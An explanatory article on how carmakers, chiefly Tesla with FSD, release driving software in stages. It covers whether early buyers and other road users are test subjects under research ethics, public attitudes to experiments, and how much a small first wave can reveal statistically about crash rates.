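# Staged rollout of automated driving features: are early buyers test users, and what is owed to them and to others on the road?

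## How do carmakers release driving software in stages?

Some carmakers update a car's driving software over a wireless connection after the car has left the factory. The car installs the new version while parked, and on the next trip it may brake, steer or pick lanes differently. Makers usually send the new version to a small group of cars first, then to more over days, weeks or, for a wholly new feature, years. Engineers call this a staged rollout. If the maker watches the first group for faults so that it can stop or reverse the release, the rollout is also called a canary release, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas.

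Web and phone companies have long released software in stages, and few of their users mind. Driving software is riskier because a bad version can injure people instead of just freezing their phones. Those at risk include the person in the driver's seat, who at least bought the feature, and pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who agreed to nothing. So people argue about whether early customers are in effect test users, and about what the carmaker owes them and everyone else on the road. Most of the public evidence comes from Tesla and its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, though other carmakers stage their releases too.

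### Assistance and automation

How much harm a faulty release can do depends partly on whether a human is supervising the software. Carmakers and regulators classify driving automation on a scale from level 0 to level 5, set by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but a human does all the driving. A level 1 system either steers or controls speed, as cruise control with distance keeping does. A level 2 system does both at the same time, and a human must supervise it at all times. Levels 0 to 2 all count as driver assistance.

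Automated driving begins at level 3, where the system does all the driving in certain conditions and the human may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no human backup as long as it stays within the area and conditions its maker has set. Driverless robotaxis operate at this level. Level 5 would work the same way, but in any place or weather.

The levels classify systems by who is responsible, which is easy to confuse with how well they drive. A system that can drive from a garage in one city to a car park in another without anyone touching the wheel is still level 2 if its maker requires a driver to watch it. This matters for a staged rollout because the customer in a level 2 car is the safeguard against faults the maker has not yet found.

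FSD is Tesla's level 2 system for private cars. The product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists automatic lane changes, parking, recognition of traffic lights and stop signs, and steering on any type of road. Tesla has promised more than level 2 in the system's name and marketing. When version 14 came out, the electric-car news site Electrek (2025) wrote that people would likely praise FSD if Tesla sold it as driver assistance. Electrek objected that Tesla instead sells it as something that will become level 4, although the system still needs a driver's attention at all times and can make dangerous mistakes.

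### From the simulator to the driveway

Carmakers can update driving software over the air, so the owner doesn't have to take the car to a workshop. The maker's server holds a list of which cars may receive each software version. A car on the list downloads the files over Wi-Fi or a mobile connection, checks a digital signature to confirm they came from the maker, and installs them while stationary. The maker can choose cars for the list on any basis, such as model, onboard computer generation, country, the owner's driving record, or chance. It can release software cautiously largely because it can also freeze the list at any moment.

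Carmakers normally test a new version of the software in a simulator first. Engineers run recorded trips and invented scenes, repeating the same few seconds thousands of times while changing details such as a car's speed or the position of a child at the kerb. This puts nobody at risk, but the simulated pedestrians do only what a person or another model makes them do.

The next stage may be shadow mode, in which the new software runs in cars on real roads but can't steer or brake. It processes the car's camera images and computes what it would do while the driver or the existing software controls the car. If the driver brakes for a cyclist and the new software would have carried on, the car records the disagreement and can upload the clip for engineers to work out which was right. A maker with a large fleet can collect rare scenes this way that no one would have thought to put in a simulator,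 at no extra risk to anyone.

Shadow mode can't show the consequences of the software's own choices, because a human is driving. If the software would have drifted half a metre to the left in a bend, the car still follows the human's line. The next image is taken from that line, and the lorry alongside never has to react. Errors that compound, or that depend on how other people respond, appear only once the software has control.

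Carmakers usually release a new version to their own staff first, starting with engineers and trained test drivers and then employees more broadly, who use it on their way to work. They then release it to early access users, who are customers that receive a driving feature before most other owners, and finally to everyone else.

A Tesla release may leave out whole models, model years or countries, according to *Tesla Release 2026.3 statistics and heat map*, a tracking page from EV Inventory. The page showed release 2026.3, which included FSD, on 0.03% of cars. In Europe, a public authority must also approve the system before customers may use it. Tesla compiled its *Article 39* dashboard for that approval, and the evidence in it includes tests on fixed routes in six major European cities.

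### Tesla's stages from 2020 to 2026

Tesla gave FSD to its first customers in October 2020, labeled "Beta", the software industry's term for a product its maker still considers unfinished. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was choosing expert and careful drivers, and the group stayed small for about a year. In the autumn of 2021 Tesla began what was in effect a canary release, admitting more owners according to a driving score it computed from their cars' data. Musk announced that the first batch would be about 1,000 owners with a perfect score, and that Tesla would wait a few days to see how it went before admitting owners with scores of 99 and below.

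In version 12, Tesla used a neural network trained on video of human drivers for city driving, where earlier versions had relied on a large body of hand-written code. Tesla sent version 12.1 to about 15,000 employee cars before customers had it, making the employee stage alone about fifteen times the size of the first scored batch of 2021. In 2024 Tesla also replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised". The driver's duty to supervise did not change, but the name now refers to that duty instead of indicating that the product is unfinished.

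At the end of 2024, early access users received version 13 about two weeks before the wide release. That looks much faster than the rollout that began in 2020, when the first customers had the software almost to themselves for a year. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the 2020 release introduced a new product and version 13 upgraded an existing one. Still, the early group could protect later users only from faults that appeared within those two weeks.

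The order of release also depends on hardware. Tesla has sold cars with successive generations of driving computer, including Hardware 3 and the newer Hardware 4 (also called AI3 and AI4). Tesla sent version 13.2.6 first to the Cybertruck, its pickup, and then to other models with Hardware 4, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla’s AI4 Model S, 3, X, and Y get the new FSD*. All of them got the same firmware number, but the Cybertruck lacked some of the features. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v12.6 is a scaled-down version of FSD v13* describes how Tesla cut down the newer highway software to fit the older computers in Hardware 3 cars. One of the first people to receive this version was an early access tester with a YouTube channel about his Teslas.

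Version 14 followed in October 2025. Version 14.3 went to Hardware 4 cars as update 2026.2.9.6 and changed the name "Autopilot" to "Self-Driving" on the car's screen, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. The product's full name still ended in "Supervised".

Much of what outsiders know about the size of each wave comes from third-party services to which Tesla owners connect their cars. These samples are small and not random. Tesla Oracle was already calling the release of version 13.2.6 a wide rollout when more than 1,300 (7.4%) of the roughly 18,000 cars contributing data to one such service, TeslaFi, had it. Another tracker, Teslascope's *Update Rollout* page, recorded 26 installations of one June 2026 update on the first day, then 40, 63 and 116 on the next three days. All 245 cars had Hardware 4, about 96% of those with a known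 country were in the United States, and 242 had previously been running the same update. That last figure may mean that Tesla sends successive builds to much the same set of cars, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

The software can change partway through a staged rollout, although by definition it sends every group the same version. In the summer of 2026, Tesla started an ordinary update, 2026.20.6, with about 1% of cars, according to BASENOR's *Tesla 2026.20.6 Rolling Out* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Within days it had moved on to a corrected version, 2026.20.6.1, which reached some 230 tracked cars and then, in a second wave, about 2,200 more. Owners still waiting for the first version could expect the corrected one instead. The first group may therefore run a build that most owners never see, and later groups may run one that the first group has tried only briefly or not at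 all.

### Two other carmakers

General Motors restricts where its system can be used more than who can use it. When it introduced Super Cruise, a level 2 system for hands-free driving, on a Cadillac saloon in 2017, the system worked only on divided highways that the company had mapped in advance, about 130,000 miles in the United States and Canada. Any buyer of an equipped car could use it on those highways. GM then added roads and models in steps, and in 2022 it announced an expansion to about 400,000 miles, including some undivided highways. The early buyers were still the first members of the public to use Super Cruise, but they used it on the roads that are easiest for a car to handle, with no oncoming traffic, few pedestrians and no junctions with lights.

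The Chinese carmaker XPeng released its assistance system for urban streets city by city. It began in September 2022 with a pilot programme in Guangzhou, its home town, for selected owners of one model. Shenzhen and Shanghai followed in 2023, and during 2024 XPeng opened the function across China. The rollout started slowly partly because the early version relied on high-definition maps, which the Chinese authorities approved one city at a time.

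Tesla's first waves differ from both because its early users, though few, could use FSD on nearly any road in the countries where it was available. Any risk from a new build is therefore spread thinly across a continent. XPeng's pilot concentrated the risk in one city, where the company could also watch it more closely.

### Version 15

For version 15, Tesla added a stage. By July 2026 it was running an early build, with about 40% of the planned improvements, in its own robotaxis, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The fleet of modified Model Y cars offered unsupervised rides in six cities in two US states. It had covered more than 380,000 miles, but that total includes every software version the fleet had run, so it does not show how far version 15 had been driven. In hardware terms, the robotaxis are a fair test for private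 cars, since they use the same Hardware 4 and differ from the retail Model Y only by a communication unit. However, their six cities are a much narrower sample of roads than private owners would drive on.

An early build went into a fleet that was already selling unsupervised rides, and private owners, who have to supervise, got version 15 about four months later. This order is odd, because one would expect software to drive under human supervision before it enters a driverless service.

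The first customers received FSD v15 on 21 November 2026. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Tesla's release notes, which describe an upgrade to "every part of the end-to-end driving network". *Tesla FSD v15* (Schock, 2026) reports that Musk put the new neural network at roughly ten billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with about one billion in version 14. So this was a largely new driving system, and Tesla claimed a large safety gain for it without publishing the baseline rate.

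Accounts differ on who first received version 15 of Tesla's FSD software. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that it went to early access users. Schock (2026), drawing on the enthusiasts' site Not a Tesla App, reports in *Tesla FSD v15 startet* that it also went to a first set of other customers, apparently only those with a revised Model Y from late 2025 or 2026, in the United States and Canada. Either way, the group was tiny, with practically none of the fleet on version 15.0.1 at that point, according to the site's statistics. Cars with Hardware 3 will not get version 15.

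One of these first users, Sawyer Merritt, who publishes videos about Tesla, drove the new version for about 25 minutes and found it more cautious around pedestrians than version 14. Nedelea reports that when Merritt tapped a different parking space on the screen, nothing happened, and he had to take over, select the space and engage FSD again. DoNews' *特斯拉提前推送FSD v15.0.2，聚焦稳定性修复与泊车优化预期* (2026), a machine-written Chinese brief, reports that by early December Musk and a Tesla engineer had promised a patch for parking and for choosing a destination by tapping the new display. It also mentions a purple tint at night and display lag as faults that Tesla was still working on.

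Tesla released version 15.0.2 of its Full Self-Driving software first, sending it to Model Y Long Range cars in Florida and some other places, with stability fixes and no new features listed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSDv15.0.2开启推送，Model Y长续航首批更新* (2026). Tessie's tracker page, *2026.38.6.12 release notes & statistics*, gives 2 December as the date of the update that included this version and marks the update as still rolling out.

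As of early December 2026, the wide release had not happened. Musk had said on 21 November that it would come the next month, and answered "Yeah" when someone asked whether it would arrive with Tesla's usual holiday update, but Schock found no official date and notes that Musk's timetables often slip. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to 中财网's *FSD V15推送落地 车端机器人端泛化能力双升* (2026). Not all of those cars can run version 15, but the software could still go from a small fraction of the fleet to hundreds of thousands of cars within about six weeks.

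Owners of private cars will still have to watch the road. Musk says the robotaxis run the same version, but Schock (2026) points out in *FSD 15 ist da* that the release notes for private cars don't mention driving without supervision. If the parking patch arrives on time, most owners will start with a newer build than either of the two that the first customers tried in November and the first days of December.

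## Is a staged rollout an experiment on the public?

A staged rollout is an experiment in the usual sense if the carmaker changes something in order to find out what happens. A carmaker that sends software to a few cars and compares their hard braking every evening with that of the rest of the fleet is running an experiment. One that sends the same software to the same number of cars only to avoid overloading its servers, or because it is still waiting for approval in a second country, is not, although a pedestrian couldn't tell the two rollouts apart. The label matters because people expect experimenters to ask permission, watch for harm and stop if they find it.

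### Four kinds of partial release

Plain phased delivery requires nothing except an order of delivery. The maker needs no question and never has to look at the first group.

In a beta test, the maker gives unfinished software to willing users to find out what is wrong with it. That question is open-ended, and the maker does not have to compare the testers with anyone else. The testers are usually people who like new things and forgive faults.

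A canary release is more demanding. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for software engineers, describes it as making a change in only part of a service, for a limited time, and evaluating the result. The part that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. The engineers decide beforehand what counts as acceptable behaviour. If the canary produces many more errors than the control, they pause the release and roll it back. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. Engineers might miss the fault in the overall figure, so they have to split the figures by version. Google also warns against comparing a system before and after a change, because people use a service differently on a Monday than at the weekend. Weather and holiday traffic would cause the same problem for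 cars.

In an A/B test, the maker assigns users at random to the current version or the modified one, then compares measurements from the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the software, so the maker can attribute a difference in the measurements to the software. Chance can still make the groups differ in other ways, especially when they are small.

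Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". That description fits a website, where the operator can send any request to either version, but it fits cars less well if the maker picks the first customers for their enthusiasm or careful driving. Semaphore, which sells software tools, distinguishes test versions that keen users choose to download, such as Firefox's nightly builds, from canary deployments, in which the operator gives some users the new version and keeps the rest as a control. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, adds that the method is harder to use for software on people's own computers and phones, where the maker has less control. Cars fall in between, since the maker decides which cars may have a version but the owner may put off installing it.

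| | Comparison group | Random assignment | Question to be answered | Stop rule | Intention to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain phased delivery | Not needed | Not needed | None | Not needed | Not needed |
| Beta test | Not needed | Not needed; testers usually volunteer | What is wrong with it? | Not needed | Yes |
| Canary release | Needed | Helpful but not needed | Is it worse than the old version? | Needed | Yes, enough to decide whether to go on |
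| A/B test | Needed | Normally needed | Which version does better on a chosen measure? | Wise, but not part of the definition | Yes |

### Where Tesla's rollouts fit

The first FSD release, in October 2020, was a beta test in fact as well as in name, because Tesla gave unfinished software to a few chosen drivers.

The batches of autumn 2021 were closer to a canary release, because Tesla planned to pause after the first batch and see how things went. The owners still waiting could have served as a comparison group, but a poor one, because Tesla had chosen the first batch for their perfect driving scores. A low crash count among them would partly reflect the drivers. A stop rule would also name the result that halts the release, which a plan to see how things go doesn't do.

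Later rollouts are harder to classify. When Tesla sent version 13.2.6 to the Cybertruck before other models, the order followed the hardware, as it might in simple phased delivery. For two weeks, only early access users had version 13, which could have been a beta test or a canary release, depending on what Tesla measured. The clearest outward sign of a canary release came in summer 2026, when Tesla replaced an ordinary update with a corrected build partway through the rollout, though Tesla may have found the fault some other way.

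Version 15 looks like a beta test so far, with enthusiasts describing its faults in public. It may also be a canary release, if Tesla is comparing cars running it with those still on version 14.

Public data from third-party trackers show which cars received a version and when, but they don't show how Tesla chose those cars, what it measured or what would have made it stop the rollout. Nobody can use these data to rule out A/B tests, because a random draw from the eligible cars would look like any other small wave. Nearly all the cars in the Teslascope sample had the same earlier update, but this is only slight evidence against a new random draw for each update.

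### A/B tests in real cars

At least one carmaker has run an A/B test on cars in daily use. *Size matters?* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2021) describes the test without naming the company, but it was probably Volvo. Two of the five authors worked at Volvo Cars, which supported the research, and all the drivers lived in the Swedish county that includes Gothenburg.

The software under test managed energy use in electrified cars, using a prediction of the route to reduce consumption. It didn't steer or brake. The team leased 28 cars of one model to employees, who used them as their main family cars. For twenty weeks all 28 ran version A while the team recorded 51 signals, including speed, engine use and position, ten times a second. Then 14 cars switched to version B for two weeks while the other 14 stayed on A. The team didn't have to install anything to make the switch, because the program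 could take its settings from either the car or a server.

With so few cars, a random split could easily put most of the long-distance commuters in one group. The team therefore split the fleet 1,000 times and kept the most even split. They described each car by six features of its past use that correlated with the outcome they wanted to lower. For each split, they fitted a statistical model to estimate from those features the probability that a car was in a particular group, known as its propensity score. If the groups are alike, the model can do little better than chance, and every car scores close to 0.5. The team paired each car with one in the other group that had a similar score, added up the differences in score within pairs, and chose the split with the smallest total. In that split, every score was between 0.45 and 0.56.

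The matching can only balance what the team measured. If the drivers of the 14 cars on version B drove more economically in a way the six features missed, the team would mistake the drivers' effect for the software's. The team also couldn't tell when a different member of the household was driving, though they thought this mattered little for software that doesn't interact with the driver.

Version B lowered the outcome by 0.180 on a scale running from the lowest value to the highest. Comparing the same cars before and after the switch gave a smaller effect, 0.134, and the matched comparison had a standard deviation about 38% lower. Liu and colleagues give no confidence interval and keep the details of the software confidential, so their test is better evidence that a carmaker can compare versions on a small fleet than that version B saves much energy. The test was also helped by having a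 measurement from every trip. The 28 cars made more than 13,000 trips in the first twenty weeks, whereas a fleet that size might go years without a serious crash.

Liu, Bosch and colleagues (2021) describe the software needed for such tests in a companion paper, *An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software*, and report having used their design "on a considerable scale". So the 28 cars may not have been an isolated trial.

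The company had set up the fleet to get quick feedback on new functions, but the team did not tell the drivers the details of the test. Social media companies usually disclose even less. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, they don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. The risk is usually minimal, since most of these tests compare messages or layouts. Testing an energy manager is not much riskier, since a poor one wastes some fuel. Testing two ways of braking for cyclists would be much more dangerous, and the custom of not asking for consent comes from settings where little can go wrong.

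### The legal definition of research

In the United States, the main legal definition of research on people is in federal rules called the Common Rule, the text of which is in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The rules define research as a systematic investigation, which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if an investigator obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them and then uses it, or if the investigator obtains or uses their identifiable private information. Intervening includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes.

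Plain phased delivery doesn't meet the first part of this definition, because nobody is investigating anything. A canary release or an A/B test can be systematic enough to meet it.

Most rollouts probably don't meet the definition's requirement of generalizable knowledge. A maker that wants to know whether version 15.0.2 is fit for more cars is checking one product. If it wants to know whether drivers watch the road less as the software improves, and plans to publish the answer, it is doing research, perhaps with the same cars on the same day. The line is not sharp, because the definition doesn't specify how general the knowledge has to be. A critic could say that lessons about how a neural network handles junctions apply well beyond one version.

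If a rollout did count as research, the driver would probably be a human subject, because the maker changes how the car behaves and collects data on how the driver responds. A cyclist in front of the car is a less certain case. The software changes her surroundings too, but she becomes a subject only if the investigator also obtains and uses information about her, as a study of near misses with cyclists might. The part of the definition about private information would seldom cover her, because she can't expect to go unobserved on a public street.

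A carmaker seldom has to settle any of this, because the rules cover only research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only where the agency has acted to apply the policy to that research. Having to meet vehicle safety standards doesn't by itself bring a carmaker's research under the rules. The US Department of Transportation does apply its own version of them to work it pays for. Its contract clause *Protection of Human Subjects* (2022) requires contractors to follow those rules and maintain a committee that reviews projects involving human subjects. A carmaker studying driver attention under such a contract would have to comply, but normally wouldn't when sending software to its customers at its own expense.

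A drug company can't avoid oversight by paying for its own trial, because the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules. The definition that Marshall University quotes from those rules starts with any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a new drug, and at least one human. The experimenter doesn't have to be seeking general knowledge. Driving software isn't a test article in this sense.

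A privately funded rollout normally needs no approval from an ethics committee. That is mostly because of who is paying, so the lack of a requirement is weak evidence about whether the public is taking part in an experiment. The Common Rule leaves state and local protections in force, and vehicle law determines whether a carmaker needs a permit to test on public roads.

### New technology as a social experiment

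Some philosophers and sociologists use the word "experiment" more broadly. Krohn and Weyer described the introduction of new technologies as real-world experiments, because some risks are unpredictable and appear only in use. Building on their work, van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have not operated it enough to judge its risks and benefits from experience. A bridge of a known design would not qualify, but automated vehicles are among his examples.

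A technology can be in use for years and still be untested in some respects. Van de Poel gives the example of nuclear power, which had been in operation for more than fifty years while there was still very little experience of storing waste for thousands of years. Similarly, FSD has been on the road since 2020, but customers had barely tried the version 15 network when Tesla released it. An update that only fixes the display, by contrast, would hardly be experimental.

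He doesn't conclude that society should refuse such experiments. He starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described: early on, people can still change a technology but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, it may be too entrenched to change. He proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring what happens and adjusting, which sounds a lot like a well-run staged rollout. Someone who accepts his view can call the rollout an experiment and still prefer it to the alternatives.

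To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel adapted the requirements of three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule) to technology. He arrived at sixteen conditions, derived from four principles of medical ethics and a principle of responsibility.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy. 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop. 4. Containment of risks as far as is reasonable. 5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. A flexible set-up that doesn't lock society into the technology. 7. No undermining of resilience. |
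| Doing good, and responsibility | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit. 9. Clear responsibilities for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Subjects are informed. 11. Democratically legitimate bodies approve. 12. Subjects can influence the experiment. 13. Subjects can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit. 15. A fair distribution of hazards and benefits. 16. Harm is reversible, or those harmed get compensation. |

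Staging helps most with avoiding harm, because small waves let a maker scale up gradually, and a maker that can send corrections over the air can adapt quickly if it is willing to. Condition 1 is stricter than it looks, because it counts against a maker that uses customers to learn something it could have learned from a simulator or shadow mode.

The conditions on autonomy are harder to meet. A driver can withdraw by switching the system off, but a pedestrian can't realistically withdraw from the street. Van de Poel doesn't require everyone's individual consent, because nobody could identify all the people affected and each of them would have a veto, however large the benefit to society. His condition 11 requires collective approval instead, though that alone doesn't settle what the maker owes to people who never agreed. The European requirement that a public authority approve the system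 comes closer to collective approval than the American practice of letting carmakers declare that their own vehicles meet the standards.

Such a definition is too broad, because nearly every release of substantially new driving software meets it. Sending version 15 to every compatible car on the same night would also have been a social experiment, with no comparison group and many more people exposed to any fault. If calling a rollout an experiment is a criticism, it applies more strongly to releasing the software to everyone at once.

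### Objecting to the test but not to the release

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics at the American health system Geisinger, thinks people often accept an untested policy when someone in charge imposes it on everybody, but object when the same person tries two policies on different people to see which is better. She considers this backwards, and argues in a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, that health systems, businesses, schools and governments "often have an ethical obligation to experiment" to learn what their policies do.

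*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether people react this way. Each participant read a short story in which someone imposed policy A, imposed policy B, or ran a randomised test of the two, then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study's story, a hospital director wanted doctors to remember safety precautions. Printing them on the doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average and putting them on a poster scored 4.35, but testing one against the other scored 2.74.

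One story was about the design of autonomous vehicles. Of the participants who read only about policy A, 11.5% objected, compared with 19.0% of those who read only about policy B and 28.0% of those who read about the test.

Participants also gave different reasons for objecting to tests and to policies. In the four studies whose comments the team analysed, all set in medicine, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy, though nobody in those stories had asked for consent either. About 24% of those who read about a test objected to it as experimenting on people, using terms such as "guinea pigs". Only one of the 791 participants who read about an untested policy for everyone raised a similar objection.

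In the study closest to a staged rollout, people judged an imaginary walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribed drug A and others drug B. Patients saw whichever doctor was free, so chance already decided which drug they got. People still rated a formal test of the two drugs lower than prescribing without one, though in a repeat with a different sample the gap was much smaller and just short of statistical significance. Plain phased delivery puts drivers in much the same position as those patients, because two versions are already on the road. Comparing the versions' records doesn't expose anyone to a version they wouldn't have encountered anyway.

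Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think the results of Meyer's studies were misinterpreted. They imagine an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't have dairy and another 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one policy, so the critics had to estimate the rating of each person's least-liked policy. They paired ratings of policies A and B from different people, using new data from 99 participants to estimate how far one person's two ratings tend to agree. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for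 the least-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared.

In the autonomous-vehicle figures, up to 30.5% of people object to at least one of A and B if different people object to each, which is more than the 28.0% who objected to the test.

The critics had other objections to the remaining two scenarios, the hospital checklist and the blood-pressure drugs. They argued that in the checklist scenario, only the reader of the test version learns that the director has two ways to save lives and is withholding one from each patient. In the drug scenario, they argued, only the doctor who runs the test seems unsure how to treat his patients, and he may be breaking the law. These objections to the scenarios are reasonable, but I wouldn't apply them to every result.

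Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered by having each of 1,955 new participants rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, including the hospital and the walk-in clinic, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked least, so the dessert argument can't fully explain their dislike of the test.

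That explanation does seem to fit the responses to the autonomous-vehicle scenario. The 454 people who judged the scenario gave the test an average rating of 3.62 and the least-liked policy 3.31. Of these people, 42% ranked the test first and 31% ranked it last. Only 16% objected to the test but to neither policy. Heck and colleagues don't know why this scenario came out differently.

Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that experiment aversion was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the direct repeat reproduced the effect perfectly, and that the variations changed the original scenarios in several ways at once.

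The dispute over the surveys doesn't undermine Meyer's argument, which is about what people ought to object to. But the argument applies only when both options are acceptable and neither is known to be better, which limits how far it covers a staged rollout. In a rollout, the new version has hardly any record on the road compared with the old one, so someone can consistently oppose both the small wave and the full release, and want more testing by trained drivers first. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

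Once a maker has decided to release a build, though, there is a strong argument for comparing the first cars to receive it with the rest. Meyer and colleagues worry that organisations expecting a backlash will skip the comparison or carry it out in secret. In the 2020 results, more people ranked the autonomous-vehicle test best than ranked it worst when they were shown all three options together. Carmakers therefore have little reason to skip or hide the comparison, at least if people hear about the alternatives.

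## What can a small first wave detect, and what does it miss?

When a carmaker compares the first cars to receive new software with the rest of the fleet, the faults it can find depend mostly on how often they show up. If the software makes each car brake for no reason about once a week, a few hundred owners will have complained within days. If it can't recognise an overturned lorry, and cars come across one every few million miles, the first wave may never encounter one.

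### Counting rare events

Engineers compare the number of crashes with exposure, meaning the miles driven with a given software version. The expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the exposure, but the actual number varies by chance. If crashes are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is two, for example, the maker will see no crashes about 14% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time.

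A feature with no recorded crashes can still have a crash rate above zero. Suppose the chance of a crash in any one mile is F. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − F)^n, which is close to e^(−nF) when F is small and falls to 5% when nF is about 3. After n miles without a crash, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

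*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test takes much less driving for less severe events, requiring 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash. All three distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. To have an 80% chance of showing that their death rate was 20% lower than the human rate, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion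 miles.

By mid-2022, the whole FSD Beta programme had covered about 35 million miles, according to the electric-car news site InsideEVs. That is about an eighth of 275 million miles, and those 35 million were spread over many software versions, with a human supervising throughout.

Tesla now has far more than a hundred cars, so its fleet could drive 275 million miles fairly quickly, but a small first wave could not. If each car drove 30 miles a day with the system on, 10,000 cars would need two and a half years and 500,000 cars would need 18 days. A maker can therefore learn very little about a new version's death rate until nearly everyone has it, though it can learn a good deal soon afterward.

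### An example with 10,000 cars

In an example with invented round numbers, a carmaker sends a new version to 10,000 cars and monitors them for 14 days. If each car drives 30 assisted miles a day, together they cover 4.2 million miles. Ten thousand cars is a large first wave for customers, though it is smaller than the employee stage of version 12.1, which the news site Teslarati put at more than 15,000 cars.

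Suppose the new version brakes for no reason once every 1,000 miles. The cars cover 300,000 miles a day, so this would happen about 300 times a day, and the engineers should know about it by the first evening.

Now suppose that cars with the old version have one serious crash per 2 million miles. The maker should then expect 2.1 serious crashes in the fortnight if the new version has the same rate, and 4.2 if it has double the rate. The two cases are hard to tell apart, since either could easily produce three crashes. In a conventional 5% test, the maker concludes that the new version is worse only if the count is so high that an unchanged rate would reach it less than 5% of the time, which here means six or more crashes. A version with double the rate would have that many only about a quarter of the time.

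The maker needs about 18 million miles, or 60 days with the same cars, to catch the doubling 80% of the time. Over that distance the old version would cause about 9 serious crashes and the new one about 18, so waiting for the full count would mean about 9 extra serious crashes. The maker can usually stop a bad release sooner by checking the count every evening, but it then has to set a stricter threshold, because each of the sixty checks adds to the chance of a false alarm.

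The 5% threshold is a scientific convention, and a maker deciding whether to pause a release doesn't have to use it. The table gives the odds for different thresholds after the same two weeks.

| Serious crashes at which the maker pauses | Chance of pausing a version that is no worse | Chance of pausing a version with double the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 79% |
| 4 | 16% | 60% |
| 5 | 6% | 41% |
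| 6 | 2% | 25% |

Pausing at three crashes catches the doubling about as often as the 60-day test does, but it also delays a third of good releases. That seems reasonable if the pause lasts a week while engineers study the crashes. They may also learn more from the recordings than from the count. A single recording of a car driving into a parked fire engine in clear daylight is enough reason to halt the release without a significance test.

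If the first wave drove 4.2 million miles in a fortnight without a serious crash, the rate of serious crashes would probably be below one per 1.4 million miles, by the rule of three. That would rule out a doubling of the old version's rate, but it wouldn't show that the new version is as good as the old. It would also provide almost no evidence about deaths. Even if the new version killed people at ten times the average rate on US roads, there would be a 63% chance of no deaths over that distance.

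By the same arithmetic, a single fault that occurs every 5 million miles has a 57% chance of appearing during the fortnight. Once 500,000 cars have the software, it will appear about three times a day.

### What supervision hides

In a level 2 car, the crash rate depends on the driver as well as the software, because the driver catches most of the software's mistakes. The example so far has left this out. In a simple model, the crash rate is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share that drivers fail to catch.

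Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. Drivers who miss 1 error in 100 will crash once per million miles, and drivers who miss 1 in 20 will crash once per 200,000 miles. If a maker releases the software to the more careful group first and the less careful group later, the crash rate will be five times as high in the second group, even though the software is unchanged.

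Better software can lead to more crashes if drivers become less attentive. Suppose an update halves the car's errors to one per 20,000 miles, but drivers come to trust the car and miss 1 error in 20 instead of 1 in 100. They will then crash once per 400,000 miles, two and a half times as often as before the update. The increase would probably take longer than two weeks to show up, because people tend to watch a new version closely at first.

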